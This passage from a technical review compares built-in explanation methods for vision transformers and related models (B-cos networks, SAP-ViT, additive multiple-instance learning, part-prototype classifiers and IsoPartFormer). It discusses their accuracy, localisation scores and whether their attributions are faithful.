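| Small, convolutional stem | 75.7 | 74.5 | −1.2 |
| Base, convolutional stem | 76.8 | 77.1 | +0.3 |
| Large, convolutional stem | 77.9 | 77.8 | −0.1 |

The base model loses 0.9 points, far less than HiT, although the two models are about equally accurate. But the baseline is weak, since a better training recipe takes an ordinary ViT-Base above 83%. These experiments don't show whether a B-cos transformer would improve as much, and results for convolutional networks suggest that it might not. A B-cos ResNet-50 was 0.2 points behind the ordinary version after 90 epochs and 1.4 points behind under a 600-epoch recipe. B-cos versions of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, were 4.4 to 5.0 points behind.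 Böhle and colleagues point out that other researchers had tuned that recipe for the ordinary ConvNeXt.

The holistic transformers matched or beat ordinary ones in almost all configurations tested. Each transformer processed features from a frozen convolutional network, so the comparison is weaker evidence about transformers that learn from pixels. MaxOut also doubles the number of weights in the layers that use it. Without it, the B-cos models were still about as accurate as the ordinary ones at the small and base sizes, but the tiny models did worse.

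The accuracy of B-cos transformers varies widely on other datasets. Tomczyk and colleagues trained a base-sized B-cos transformer on eleven datasets and report a mean accuracy of 83.2%. Accuracy was 97.7% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes, 90.8% on pets and 89.2% on dogs, but only 75.1% on birds (CUB), 72.7% on cars and 59.2% on aircraft. They did not compare it with an ordinary transformer that had the same pretraining, so the low figures may be due to the pretraining as much as the B-cos layers. An effect of pretraining would fit these results, since ImageNet contains many breeds of dog and few types of aircraft.

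### Do the contributions fall on the right object?

Böhle and colleagues tested the explanations with the grid pointing game. They built 500 two-by-two grids from images that the model classified correctly and with high confidence, with a different class in each cell. For each class in a grid, they computed a map and measured what fraction of its positive contributions fell on the matching image. A map that spreads its contributions evenly scores 25%.

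| Explanation | Plain transformers (%) | With convolutional stem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 70–75 | 87 |
| Integrated Gradients on the same B-cos models | 55–58 | 57–58 |
| Integrated Gradients on ordinary models | 40–42 | 40–42 |
| Attention rollout | 25 | 25 |

Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank image and the real one. Rollout, whose maps do not depend on the class, does no better than spreading credit evenly across the image. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the convolutional stem helps because it gives tokens more meaningful content, so the first attention layers are less likely to mix them with similar-looking patches of unrelated things.

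Because a grid of four pictures is unlike anything in the training data, the researchers moved a 224-by-224-pixel window across the grid in steps of 112 pixels and ran the model on each window. This made the test easier for transformers than it sounds, because four of the nine windows contain only one picture and attention can't carry anything into them from the others. The holistic paper used a stricter version, which shrinks the whole grid to 224 by 224 pixels and processes it at once. In this version, Böhle and colleagues found that the B-cos contributions scored on average 2.47 times as high as rollout, the best post-hoc method on the same models, and 2.32 times as high as the best post-hoc method on ordinary transformers. In a second test, which blanked out up to a quarter of the pixels in order of importance, the B-cos contributions scored about twice as high as rollout.

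A high localisation score doesn't prove that a map is faithful. If a model used something in a neighbouring picture, a faithful map would show it and score lower, as the *B-cos Alignment* paper acknowledges. The tests show that the contributions are specific to a class and mostly fall on the right object, but they don't measure how much the logit would change if that object were removed.

Tran, Lahiani and colleagues (2024), in *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*, trained B-cos transformers on images of tissue and blood cells. Two medical experts, who didn't know which model had produced which map, judged that the B-cos models focused more on medically relevant structures. Because the maps came from attention and a post-hoc method, the study supports the claim that B-cos training changes what a model attends to, but it doesn't test the exact sum. When trained from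 scratch, the B-cos models were about two to three points less accurate than ordinary ones.

### Converting a trained model

Training a B-cos network from scratch makes no use of existing trained models. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, therefore start from an ordinary trained network. They first rewrite it without changing its output. To make the first layer accept six colour values, they split each original weight into two halves and reverse the sign of the half applied to the inverted colour. They keep the activation functions because these are also dynamic linear. A GELU, for example, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. The result is formally a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. They then set B to 2, delete the biases and fine-tune the network for 90 epochs.

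Both changes matter for the explanations. Fine-tuning a convolutional ResNet-18 with B = 1 gave a localisation score of 34%, compared with 87% for B = 2, at about the same accuracy. Keeping the biases gave a score of 47%. Restoring BatchNorm's subtraction of stored averages lowered accuracy by only half a point but reduced localisation from 87% to 29%.

Converting an ordinary transformer into a B-cos one recovers most of the accuracy that small B-cos transformers lose. In the fairest comparison, every model trains for 180 epochs in total. For a converted model, that means 90 epochs as an ordinary network and 90 as a B-cos network.

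| Model | Ordinary (%) | B-cos from scratch (%) | Converted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 72.1 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Small | 76.4 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Base | 75.8 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Large | 75.7 | 75.6 | 75.5 |
| Tiny, convolutional stem | 74.8 | 70.1 | 72.3 |
| Small, convolutional stem | 76.9 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Base, convolutional stem | 77.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Large, convolutional stem | 77.6 | 77.7 | 77.1 |

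The converted models are 0.2 to 2.8 points less accurate than the ordinary ones. In another experiment, Arya and colleagues fixed the length of the weights at one, as in the original B-cos transformation. This raised the accuracy of the converted base model to 76.9% and of the one with a convolutional stem to 78.3%, both above the ordinary models in the table. However, it lowered the accuracy of the plain tiny model to 68.5%.

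Fine-tuning saves the most training for small models. The tiny and small plain transformers needed 10 epochs of fine-tuning to match B-cos models trained from scratch for 90, while the base model needed 57 and the large one 66. The two largest models with convolutional stems never matched their counterparts trained from scratch. These figures exclude the original training, so conversion saves computation only if a trained ordinary model already exists.

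That is usually the case for large general-purpose models, which few groups can afford to train again. Arya and colleagues converted a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. After fine-tuning on ImageNet images, the converted model had a zero-shot accuracy of 59% on ImageNet, against 60% for the original, but its accuracy on car models fell from 54% to about 37%. *B-cos LM* (2025) extends the approach to pretrained language models and combines conversion with task-specific fine-tuning.

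## Is it enough to sum the patch tokens of the last layer?

Adding up the patch tokens of the last layer gives an exact sum over tokens, but it doesn't show which parts of the image the evidence came from. The approach is attractive because it changes little of the transformer. In *SAP-ViT* (2026), Zhang, Nejdl and Tang leave the encoder as it is and change only how the model computes the class from the encoder's output, whereas B-cos models replace most of a transformer's linear layers. They designed SAP-ViT for medical images, where signs of disease often occupy a small area.

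### A weighted sum of output tokens

SAP-ViT starts from a pretrained vision transformer in which the patch tokens and the class token attend to one another as usual. After the last layer it ignores the class token. A small MLP computes a score *r*<sub>i</sub> from each patch token *e*<sub>i</sub>, a softmax converts the scores into weights, and a linear classifier reads the weighted sum of the tokens. The logit for class *c* is therefore

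$$\ell_c=b_c+\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,(w_c\cdot e_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(r_i)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j)}.$$

Each term is the contribution of one output token. The weight is the same for every class, and the dot product determines whether the token counts for or against class *c*. No LayerNorm or MLP follows the sum, so the equality holds without freezing anything.

This is SLALOM's formula applied to output tokens, with *r*<sub>i</sub> as the importance and *w*<sub>c</sub>·*e*<sub>i</sub> as the value. The earlier removal formula gives the exact effect of deleting an output token, but not of deleting a patch from the image, because that changes every output token.

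Averaging the patch tokens had worked at least as well as using a class token in the CaiT experiments, so there was little reason to expect accuracy to drop.

Zhang and colleagues also add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the entropy of the weights, −Σ *α*<sub>i</sub> log *α*<sub>i</sub>. With 196 tokens, the entropy is about 5.3 when all weights are equal and zero when one token has all the weight. The penalty therefore favours explanations that involve few tokens, but it doesn't limit the information in those tokens to their own patches. With full attention, one patch token could collect information from the whole image, receive all the weight and act as a class token. The sum would then have only one term, and the position of that term might be meaningless.

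### Tracing output tokens back to the image

To deal with the mixing, Zhang and colleagues freeze the trained classifier and train a second network to estimate which input patches an output token's information came from. This network is a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to compress data into a short random code and rebuild them from that code and some extra information. For each patch, the encoder takes the token before the first layer and the token after the last, and produces a vector meant to represent the context, which is whatever the output token contains beyond its own patch. The decoder learns to rebuild the output token from this vector and the input token.

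Another small network projects the context vector into the space of input tokens. The cosine similarity between the projected vector and each input token is the matching score for that token. The final map is the sum of these scores over the *K* output tokens with the largest weights.

The alignment loss used in training seems to work against this purpose. It makes the projected vector comparable with input tokens by pulling it towards the input token of *the same patch*, although the vector is supposed to represent context from elsewhere. The encoder receives that input token, so it could satisfy the loss by copying it. If it copied perfectly, the map would show which patches resemble the selected ones, regardless of where the transformer had obtained its information. The reconstruction loss discourages copying, but the experiments don't show how the two losses balance out.

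The map also leaves out the dot products with the class vector, so it looks the same for every class and can't show evidence against any of them. Only the exact contributions, which the published maps don't show, add up to the logit. Zhang and colleagues describe the back-mapping as approximate and say it isn't guaranteed to recover each patch's causal contribution.

### Results on four medical datasets

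SAP-ViT was more accurate than a plain ViT with the same configuration and training on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested the maps by insertion and deletion. Insertion adds regions to a masked image, starting with those scored most important in the map. If the map is good, the class probability should rise quickly. Deletion removes regions in the same order, and the probability should fall quickly. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

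| Dataset | Images | Plain ViT, accuracy (%) | SAP-ViT, accuracy (%) | SAP-ViT, insertion − deletion | Best post-hoc method on the plain ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 7,023 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 0.333 | 0.183 (rollout) |
| COVID chest X-ray | 21,165 | 92.9 | 95.5 | 0.228 | 0.143 (rollout) |
| Pneumonia chest X-ray | 5,856 | 88.8 | 90.9 | 0.130 | 0.248 (LIME) |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 78.0 | 87.8 | 0.171 | 0.163 (Grad-CAM) |

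LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of an image. Grad-CAM weights a network's internal features by the gradient of the class score.

These are small datasets with two to four classes. The largest accuracy gain is on the smallest one, where the plain ViT's reported spread is 7.4 points. On brain MRI, other published networks reach 98.7% to 99.7%, though with different data splits. The results are good evidence that the additive last step doesn't reduce accuracy on tasks like these, but weaker evidence that it improves accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not test this step on ImageNet.

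They also compared SAP-ViT with IA-ViT, another model with built-in explanations, which Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer*. IA-ViT predicts from the class token. A separate "interpreter" is trained to imitate that prediction from the patch tokens, and its attention weights serve as the explanation. When Qiang and colleagues left out the imitation loss, the interpreter's accuracy at telling dogs from cats fell to 49.4%, about chance, while the predictor's stayed at 99.0%. SAP-ViT's contributions can't diverge from its prediction in this way, because the logit is their sum.

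IA-ViT was probably too weak a baseline, though. It lost about 1% of accuracy in its original tests on everyday photographs, but was 7 to 27 points behind the plain ViT in the medical tests. On breast ultrasound, its average sensitivity over three classes was 0.34, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

The post-hoc comparison has a different weakness, which is that the post-hoc methods explained the plain ViT, so the scores compare two classifiers as well as two kinds of map. SAP-ViT's advantage comes from its insertion scores, since at least one post-hoc method had a better deletion score on every dataset. A classifier that has learned to rely on a few tokens might regain its confidence after fewer patches are inserted, even if its map is mediocre. Running LIME and rollout on SAP-ViT itself would separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of the map.

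On pneumonia X-rays, LIME, Grad-CAM and rollout all beat SAP-ViT. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the signs of pneumonia are spread over the lungs, so a model that favours a few patches misses some of them. They measured how evenly texture is spread over the images and found it most diffuse in pneumonia X-rays, with a normalised entropy of 0.953. But texture was almost as diffuse in the COVID X-rays, at 0.949, and SAP-ViT did best on those. The researchers also acknowledge that texture is only a rough proxy for evidence of disease.

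The ablations show that the maps depend heavily on the entropy penalty.

| Insertion − deletion | Brain MRI | COVID | Pneumonia | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAP-ViT | 0.333 | 0.228 | 0.130 | 0.171 |
| Without the alignment loss | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.106 | 0.161 |
| Without the entropy penalty | −0.060 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.103 |

The alignment loss matters much less outside brain MRI, and on brain MRI the score without it varied widely (±0.158). The experiments don't include a version without back-mapping. That version would place each output token's contribution at its own position in the grid, which is the simplest possible map, so we don't know whether the second network improves on it.

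### Position in the last layer and origin in the image

That simplest map would be safe if an output token mainly described its own patch, but Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*. They scored each patch token of a trained ViT by its cosine similarity to the class token. The highest-scoring patch lay within the box around the labelled object in 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet, for which they used the average of all positions instead of a class token. Adding registers to the ViT didn't help (41.5%).

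The researchers then masked patches in the input image. Masking the highest-scoring half barely affected accuracy, while masking the lowest-scoring 70% cut it by up to 60%. So the tokens that most resembled the model's summary of the image were at patches whose pixels had little effect on accuracy, and their class information must have come largely from other patches.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to "lazy aggregation". They argue that labels for the whole image don't train the network to keep information in the patches it came from, and attention lets it spread into the many background patches. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a small ViT, the highest-scoring patch fell inside the box in 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%, but ImageNet accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. This fits their explanation, and HiT also loses accuracy by keeping patches separate.

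Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested the related practice of decoding patch tokens, which means applying the classifier to each patch token as if it were the class token and reading the resulting logit as the patch's evidence. They averaged these scores over the tokens on the object and over the tokens on the background, then counted the images in which the object's average was higher. For most models they used the second-to-last layer, because the final patch tokens receive no training signal in a model that classifies from its class token.

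| Model | Images in which object tokens outscore background tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT classifiers, small to large | 97.5–98.7 |
| DeiT, base | 92.2 |
| DeiT, tiny | 4.1 |
| DeiT, small | 1.4 |
| ViT-Base trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4 and 14.4 |
| DINOv2, large, without and with registers | 63.5 and 41.1 |
| Original CLIP models | 2.0–4.3 |

The small DeiT, the ordinary model closest to HiT-Small in training, classifies 90.6% of these images correctly even though its map is almost perfectly inverted. Vector length doesn't explain the inversion, because cosine similarity gives nearly the same result. CLIP's contrastive loss doesn't explain it either, since a version trained with a different loss was also inverted, at 22.5%.

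The two studies seem to disagree about ordinary classifiers. Shi and colleagues found that background tokens scored highest, while Schaffer and colleagues found that object tokens scored higher in nearly every image. Shi and colleagues used the single token most similar to the class token, whereas Schaffer and colleagues compared average logits. The training also differed, and one ViT-Base in the first study reached only 62% on ImageNet. When Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images, the random seed alone could change the outcome. In one setup, three seeds produced an aligned map, an inverted map and an uninformative one.

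### One classifier, opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a map can be inverted in a model that solves its task optimally. Their toy transformer has one attention layer and must recognise an object hidden in one of several patches. The following simplified example shows why the training loss doesn't determine which map results.

Suppose an image has three patches. The token of the patch showing the object carries 6 units of evidence for the class, and the tokens of the two background patches carry 1 unit each. Attention multiplies the total, 8, by a number *α* and adds the result to every token. The class token starts with no evidence, so it ends up with 8*α*, and the classifier divides this by *α* to get a logit of 8. The object's token ends up with 6 + 8*α*, so the same classifier gives it a score of 8 + 6/*α*, while each background token gets 8 + 1/*α*.

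| *α* | Logit | Object token | Each background token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| −1 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 100 | 8 | 8.06 | 8.01 |

The logit is the same in every row, so a loss computed from logits can't distinguish between the rows. The classifier in the actual theorem also takes a logarithm, which makes the predicted probabilities exactly optimal. Dropping the logarithm changes neither the decisions nor the order of the scores. The proof only shows what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which kind of map a real network will have.

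Unlike the model in this toy example, SAP-ViT trains the patch tokens themselves to be summed. Their contributions are real parts of the logit, whereas the decoded score of a patch token in a class-token model may play no part in the prediction. SAP-ViT can still produce inverted maps, as extending the example shows. The three patch tokens now add up to 8 + 3 × 8*α*, and a classifier that divides by 1 + 3*α* again gets 8.

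| *α* | Object's contribution | Each background patch's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 8 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 8 |

All three rows are exact sums of trained tokens, but in the last one the background gets most of the credit. An entropy penalty may not help. If *α* is very large, every token holds nearly the same mixture, so putting all the weight on a single background token would give almost the right logit with zero entropy.

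How often this happens in practice is unknown. The large DINOv2 model's map is uninformative even though its classifier reads the average of the patch tokens along with the class token. This is limited evidence, because the encoder learned without labels before anyone added the classifier, and Schaffer and colleagues decoded the patch tokens with the weights meant for the class token. A direct test would compare SAP-ViT's own contributions inside and outside annotated lesions, using the tumour masks that come with the breast ultrasound images. This would only show where the contributions fall. Tracing their origin requires changing or isolating parts of the image, as Tomczyk and colleagues do.

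### Summing tiles that never mix

Pathology has models that use an additive last step without first mixing information between image regions. A digital slide of tissue can have billions of pixels, too many for one pass through a network, so researchers cut it into tiles and encode each tile separately. The label usually applies to the whole slide, and learning from such labels is called multiple-instance learning (MIL).

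The usual attention-based model gives each tile's feature vector *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) a softmax weight *α*<sub>i</sub>, adds up the weighted vectors and applies a small nonlinear network *ψ* to the sum. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, reversed the last two steps:

$$\psi\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i f(x_i)\Bigr)\quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i \psi\bigl(\alpha_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

HiT also finishes the nonlinear processing before summing anything. Each tile's feature vector depends on that tile alone, and the tile makes a positive or negative contribution to each class.

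The weights, however, still depend on all the tiles. Javed and colleagues state that a tile's contribution is proportional to its Shapley value, which is the average change in the output from adding that tile, over all possible orders of adding the tiles. That is true if the weights stay fixed when tiles are added or removed, but a softmax recomputes them. In the earlier example with contributions of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.25, the Shapley values are about 1.06, 0.22 and 0.22 if the output for an empty image is set to zero. These are close to the contributions but not proportional to them.

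The additive form lost little or no accuracy in the original tests, which covered breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes (Camelyon16) and subtypes of lung and kidney cancer.

| Accuracy (%), ordinary → additive | Camelyon16 | Lung | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 75.1 → 73.4 | 83.0 → 86.6 | 91.8 → 90.2 |
| Attention MIL | 77.3 → 83.0 | 88.3 → 88.6 | 87.8 → 91.5 |
| TransMIL | 80.5 → 80.5 | 87.8 → 89.5 | 91.5 → 91.1 |

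Javed and colleagues suggest that the constraint reduces overfitting, which is plausible with fewer than about a thousand slides per dataset. But they don't report how much results vary between runs, and the largest gain amounts to about seven of Camelyon16's 129 test slides. TransMIL is a transformer that lets tiles attend to one another first, so its additive version has the same problem as SAP-ViT.

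A later comparison, *Quantitative Evaluation of Multiple Instance Learning Reliability For WSIs Classification* (Keshvarikhojasteh, 2024), used five random seeds and found small changes in AUC in both directions. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive slide above a random negative one. On Camelyon16, the additive form raised AUC from 0.847 to 0.861 for attention MIL and lowered it from 0.824 to 0.787 for a newer model, ACMIL. On a dataset of skin tumours in dogs, AUC fell by at most 0.004.

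Separate encoding lowers accuracy only a little here, whereas it lowers HiT's accuracy on ImageNet a lot. Tile size probably explains part of the difference. Keshvarikhojasteh used tiles 256 pixels wide, larger than the entire image that HiT receives, so each tile's encoder can relate many cells to one another. The task also suits a sum, because a single tile with tumour cells can justify the diagnosis.

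Studies disagree on whether the contributions locate tumours better than attention weights do. Javed and colleagues compared both with a pathologist's annotations on Camelyon16 and found an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.42 for contributions and 0.36 for attention, where 1 is perfect. Keshvarikhojasteh found the reverse for the additive attention model, with 0.485 for tile scores and 0.615 for attention. The studies used different feature extractors, which may explain some of the disagreement. As with the grid pointing game, a good match with the annotations wouldn't prove that a map is faithful.

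The strictest model in the later study classifies every tile separately and averages the results with equal weights, much like BagNet. On Camelyon16, it matched the tumour annotations best, with a score of 0.784, but its AUC was only 0.581, not far above chance. Tumours there often cover less than 1% of a slide, so averaging over all the tiles nearly removes their effect on the prediction. On the dog tumours, its AUC was 0.983, about the same as the attention models. The softmax is therefore needed for small lesions, but it also makes each tile's contribution depend on the other tiles.

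Some later pathology models are meant to explain what a tile shows as well as where it is. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) argues that Additive MIL's heatmaps give users limited insight. *SI-MIL* (2023) makes a linear prediction from measured properties such as the shapes of cell nuclei, so each contribution belongs to a named feature of the tissue, which a pathologist can check against the slide. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) learns its concepts automatically.

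## What happens when each image region is encoded alone?

Several vision transformers explain their predictions by object parts, such as a bird's head or wing. A photograph, unlike a pathology slide, fits into one pass through a network, so designers usually let all its patches attend to one another and pick out the parts afterwards. Tomczyk and colleagues tested five of these transformers on bird species and found that accuracy fell by 33 to 82 percentage points when the encoder had to process each part alone.

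### Models that explain by parts

The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and Tao (2018) proposed in *This Looks Like That*. For each class, it learns several prototypes, vectors that stand for typical parts such as a heron's beak. For every prototype, the network finds the position in the image whose feature vector is most similar, and a linear layer combines these similarities into logits. The explanation shows each matching region next to a similar part from a training image.

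ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT bring this idea to vision transformers. A prototype in ProtoViT consists of several small parts whose arrangement can vary (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*). *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) obtains prototypes by clustering the patch tokens of a pretrained model, and computes each logit as a weighted average of the best matches. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a fixed set of parts to look for in every image.

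Like SAP-ViT, all five models take the evidence for a part from the tokens at that part's position after attention has mixed them with other tokens.

### How the audit works

To encode a region alone, Tomczyk and colleagues delete all patch tokens outside it from the sequence and keep the class and register tokens. They first test a trained classifier this way without changing its weights, then retrain its last blocks and classification layer on isolated regions to see how much accuracy it can recover.

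They also measure leakage by changing pixels, which leaves the number of tokens the same. Let *e*<sub>n</sub> be the evidence that a classifier reports for region *n* of the full image. It reports *e*<sub>n</sub><sup>alone</sup> for the same region when everything else is missing, and *e*<sub>n</sub><sup>gone</sup> when only region *n* is missing. The average colour, a blurred copy or noise takes the place of whatever is missing. Cross-part conflation and retained evidence are then

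$$\text{conflation}=\frac{\sum_n |e_n^{\text{alone}}-e_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|},\qquad \text{retained evidence}=\frac{\sum_n |e_n^{\text{gone}}|}{\sum_n |e_n|}.$$

Suppose a classifier assigns 4 units of evidence to a heron's beak and 6 to its legs. When each part is shown with everything else blanked out, the beak gets 3 units and the legs get 4. These scores differ from the originals by 1 and 2 units, so conflation is (1 + 2)/10 = 30%. When only the beak is blanked out, its position still gets 3 units, and when only the legs are blanked out, their position still gets 5. Retained evidence is therefore (3 + 5)/10 = 80%.

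Conflation is zero for any region-faithful classifier, as long as the region outlines stay fixed during the test. Such a classifier can still retain some evidence, but only from the replacement pixels.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues had already looked for this problem in convolutional prototype networks in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). They searched for small changes outside the highlighted box that would weaken the match inside it as much as possible. Their test measures the worst case, while the isolation audit measures what happens when other regions are removed.

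### Accuracy with isolated parts

The table gives accuracy on the 200 bird species of CUB.

| Model | Original (%) | Isolated, same weights (%) | Isolated, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |

ProtoViT's accuracy falls almost to chance (0.5%). It recovers to 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues use their own model's parts as the regions. They conclude that the protocol did not cause the drop, but the result shows that much of the drop depends on which regions the protocol isolates.

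The accuracy drop with unchanged weights probably exaggerates how much information a classifier needs from outside each region. A network that has always received a full set of tokens may fail on a small subset because the input is unfamiliar. Retraining brings PDiscoFormer within 3.7 points of its original accuracy, which supports this explanation. Its parts contain nearly enough information by themselves, but the original network also used information from outside them, so its explanations were still misleading.

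Retraining is also an imperfect test. On cars, the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' model drops from 94.2% to 1.9% when parts are isolated and recovers only to 21.9% after retraining. PDiscoFormer reaches 88.1% with isolated car parts, so such parts can be informative, and the 21.9% figure may reflect poor parts or failed training. On aircraft, PDiscoFormer's accuracy rises from 50.6% in its original form to 84.7% after retraining under isolation, so its original training must have gone badly.

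### Evidence from outside the part

The pixel tests avoid the problem of missing tokens. The figures below are for 200 bird images, with the average colour as the replacement. The last two rows show IsoPartFormer, the classifier that Tomczyk and colleagues built to pass their audit, and a version of it with full attention.

| Model | Cross-part conflation (%) | Retained evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
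| ProtoPNet | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20.7 | 85.6 |
| IsoPartFormer with full attention | 20.4 | 86.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0 | 5.9 |

These percentages depend on where zero falls on a model's score scale. If removing a part lowers the score from 5.0 to 4.2, 84% of the evidence remains. Subtracting 4 from every score changes no prediction, but the same drop then goes from 1.0 to 0.2, and only 20% remains. Removing either the part or everything around it hardly changes ProtoViT's scores. The evidence may be in both places, or ProtoViT's prototypes may match almost anything fairly well.

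Comparing the two versions of IsoPartFormer is safer because they use the same parts and the same kind of score. Full attention raises retained evidence from 5.9% to 86.0%, which strongly suggests that attention causes the leakage.

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on any classifier's explanations. They trained linear classifiers to predict attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, from the features of a single part. They then took the average precision for the part that the attribute describes and subtracted the average precision for the other parts. A difference near zero means that the features of the bird's head, for example, predict the wing's colour about as well as the wing's features do.

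This result could also arise without leakage, since birds with dark heads often have dark wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared two ways of computing a part's features. In late masking, the encoder processes the whole image and the researchers then average the tokens inside the part. In early masking, attention stays within the part in every layer, so its features can help predict another part's traits only through real correlations between the two parts.

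| Encoder | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

The difference is larger with early masking for every encoder that Aniraj and colleagues compared. They describe the increase as about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but it ranges from 1.2 to 3.7 times for birds and from 4 to 15 times for faces. The effect is clearer on faces, probably because wearing a hat is a poor predictor of smiling, while the colours of a bird's parts are closely related.

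A test on chest X-rays measured how often the part of the image that most strongly predicted a disease overlapped the area that radiologists had marked. For RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on X-rays, early masking raised the average rate from 53% to 62% across conditions that included some rare ones. For collapsed lung the rate rose from 40% to 90%, but all the reported rates for that condition are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test used only about ten images of it.

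### A classifier made of isolated parts

IsoPartFormer separates the object from the background by comparing pretrained features across images, and crops the photograph to the object. It then assigns each patch of the object to one of six parts by comparing the patch's features with centres learned without part labels. During training, the model also divides the six parts into 16 smaller ones, which helps it find boundaries that match the animal's anatomy.

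A DINOv2 encoder processes each part separately, with its own copy of the class and register tokens. The model shifts the position embeddings so that the part lies at the centre of the grid. Patches within a part attend to one another as usual. The model represents each part by the average of its final patch tokens.

Some evidence depends on the combination of two parts, so the model also computes a description of every pair. It takes the tokens of both parts from an intermediate layer, where they are still separate, and passes them together through the last few blocks. Six parts form 15 pairs, and each part passes through these blocks once alone and five times in pairs. Processing the pairs does not change the descriptions of the individual parts.

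Every class *c* has a learned prototype *P*<sub>ck</sub> for each part *k* and *Q*<sub>c,uv</sub> for each pair (*u*, *v*). If *f*<sub>k</sub> and *f*<sub>uv</sub> are the normalised descriptions of a part and a pair, the logit is

$$z_c=\sum_k s\,w_k\bigl(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\bigr)+\sum_{(u,v)}\frac{s'}{|E|}\bigl(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\bigr).$$

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the part's share of the object's area, |*E*| is the number of pairs, and *s* and *s*′ are learned scales. No term can be positive, because a cosine never exceeds 1. Each term measures how far a part or pair falls short of a perfect match.

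For example, suppose a bird has two parts, a head with 40% of the area and a body with 60%, and the scales are 10 and 5. The cosines for "heron" are 0.9 for the head, 0.7 for the body and 0.8 for the pair. For "stork" they are 0.6, 0.65 and 0.5.

| | Heron | Stork | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.4 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| Body | −1.8 | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| Head and body together | −1.0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
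| Logit | −3.2 | −6.2 | 3.0 |

The differences between classes are more informative than the terms themselves. The body's term is the lowest in the "heron" column, yet the body slightly favours "heron". IsoPartFormer's explanations therefore show how much each term favours the predicted class over the average of the next three classes.

The training loss includes the usual loss on the full logit, plus a classification loss on each part and each pair alone. The added terms discourage the model from relying on just one part.

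### What isolation costs and what it gains

Isolation lowers IsoPartFormer's accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points compared with the same model with full attention.

| Encoder | Dataset | Full attention (%) | Isolated parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Birds | 92.2 | 90.7 |
| ViT-B | Aircraft | 93.5 | 90.3 |
| ViT-B | Cars | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| ViT-g | Birds | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| ViT-g | Aircraft | 94.6 | 91.5 |
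| ViT-g | Cars | 95.0 | 93.3 |

With the very large ViT-g encoder, IsoPartFormer also has a higher average accuracy over eleven datasets (94.3%) than any of the original part-based models. But Zhu and colleagues' model averages 93.7% with a ViT-B, and IsoPartFormer averages 93.0% with an encoder of that size.

The main gain is that a part's contribution now predicts the effect of removing that part from the image. The rank correlation between the claimed contributions and the actual effects is 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the five earlier models. It may fall short of 1 partly because removing a part also changes the five pairs it belongs to. Rank correlation compares only order, so it doesn't show that the contributions match the effects in size.

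In another test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of the pictured object with the same part from a bird, car or aircraft of a different class. Evidence from the new part pointed to that part's class in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original image's class in at most 0.5%.

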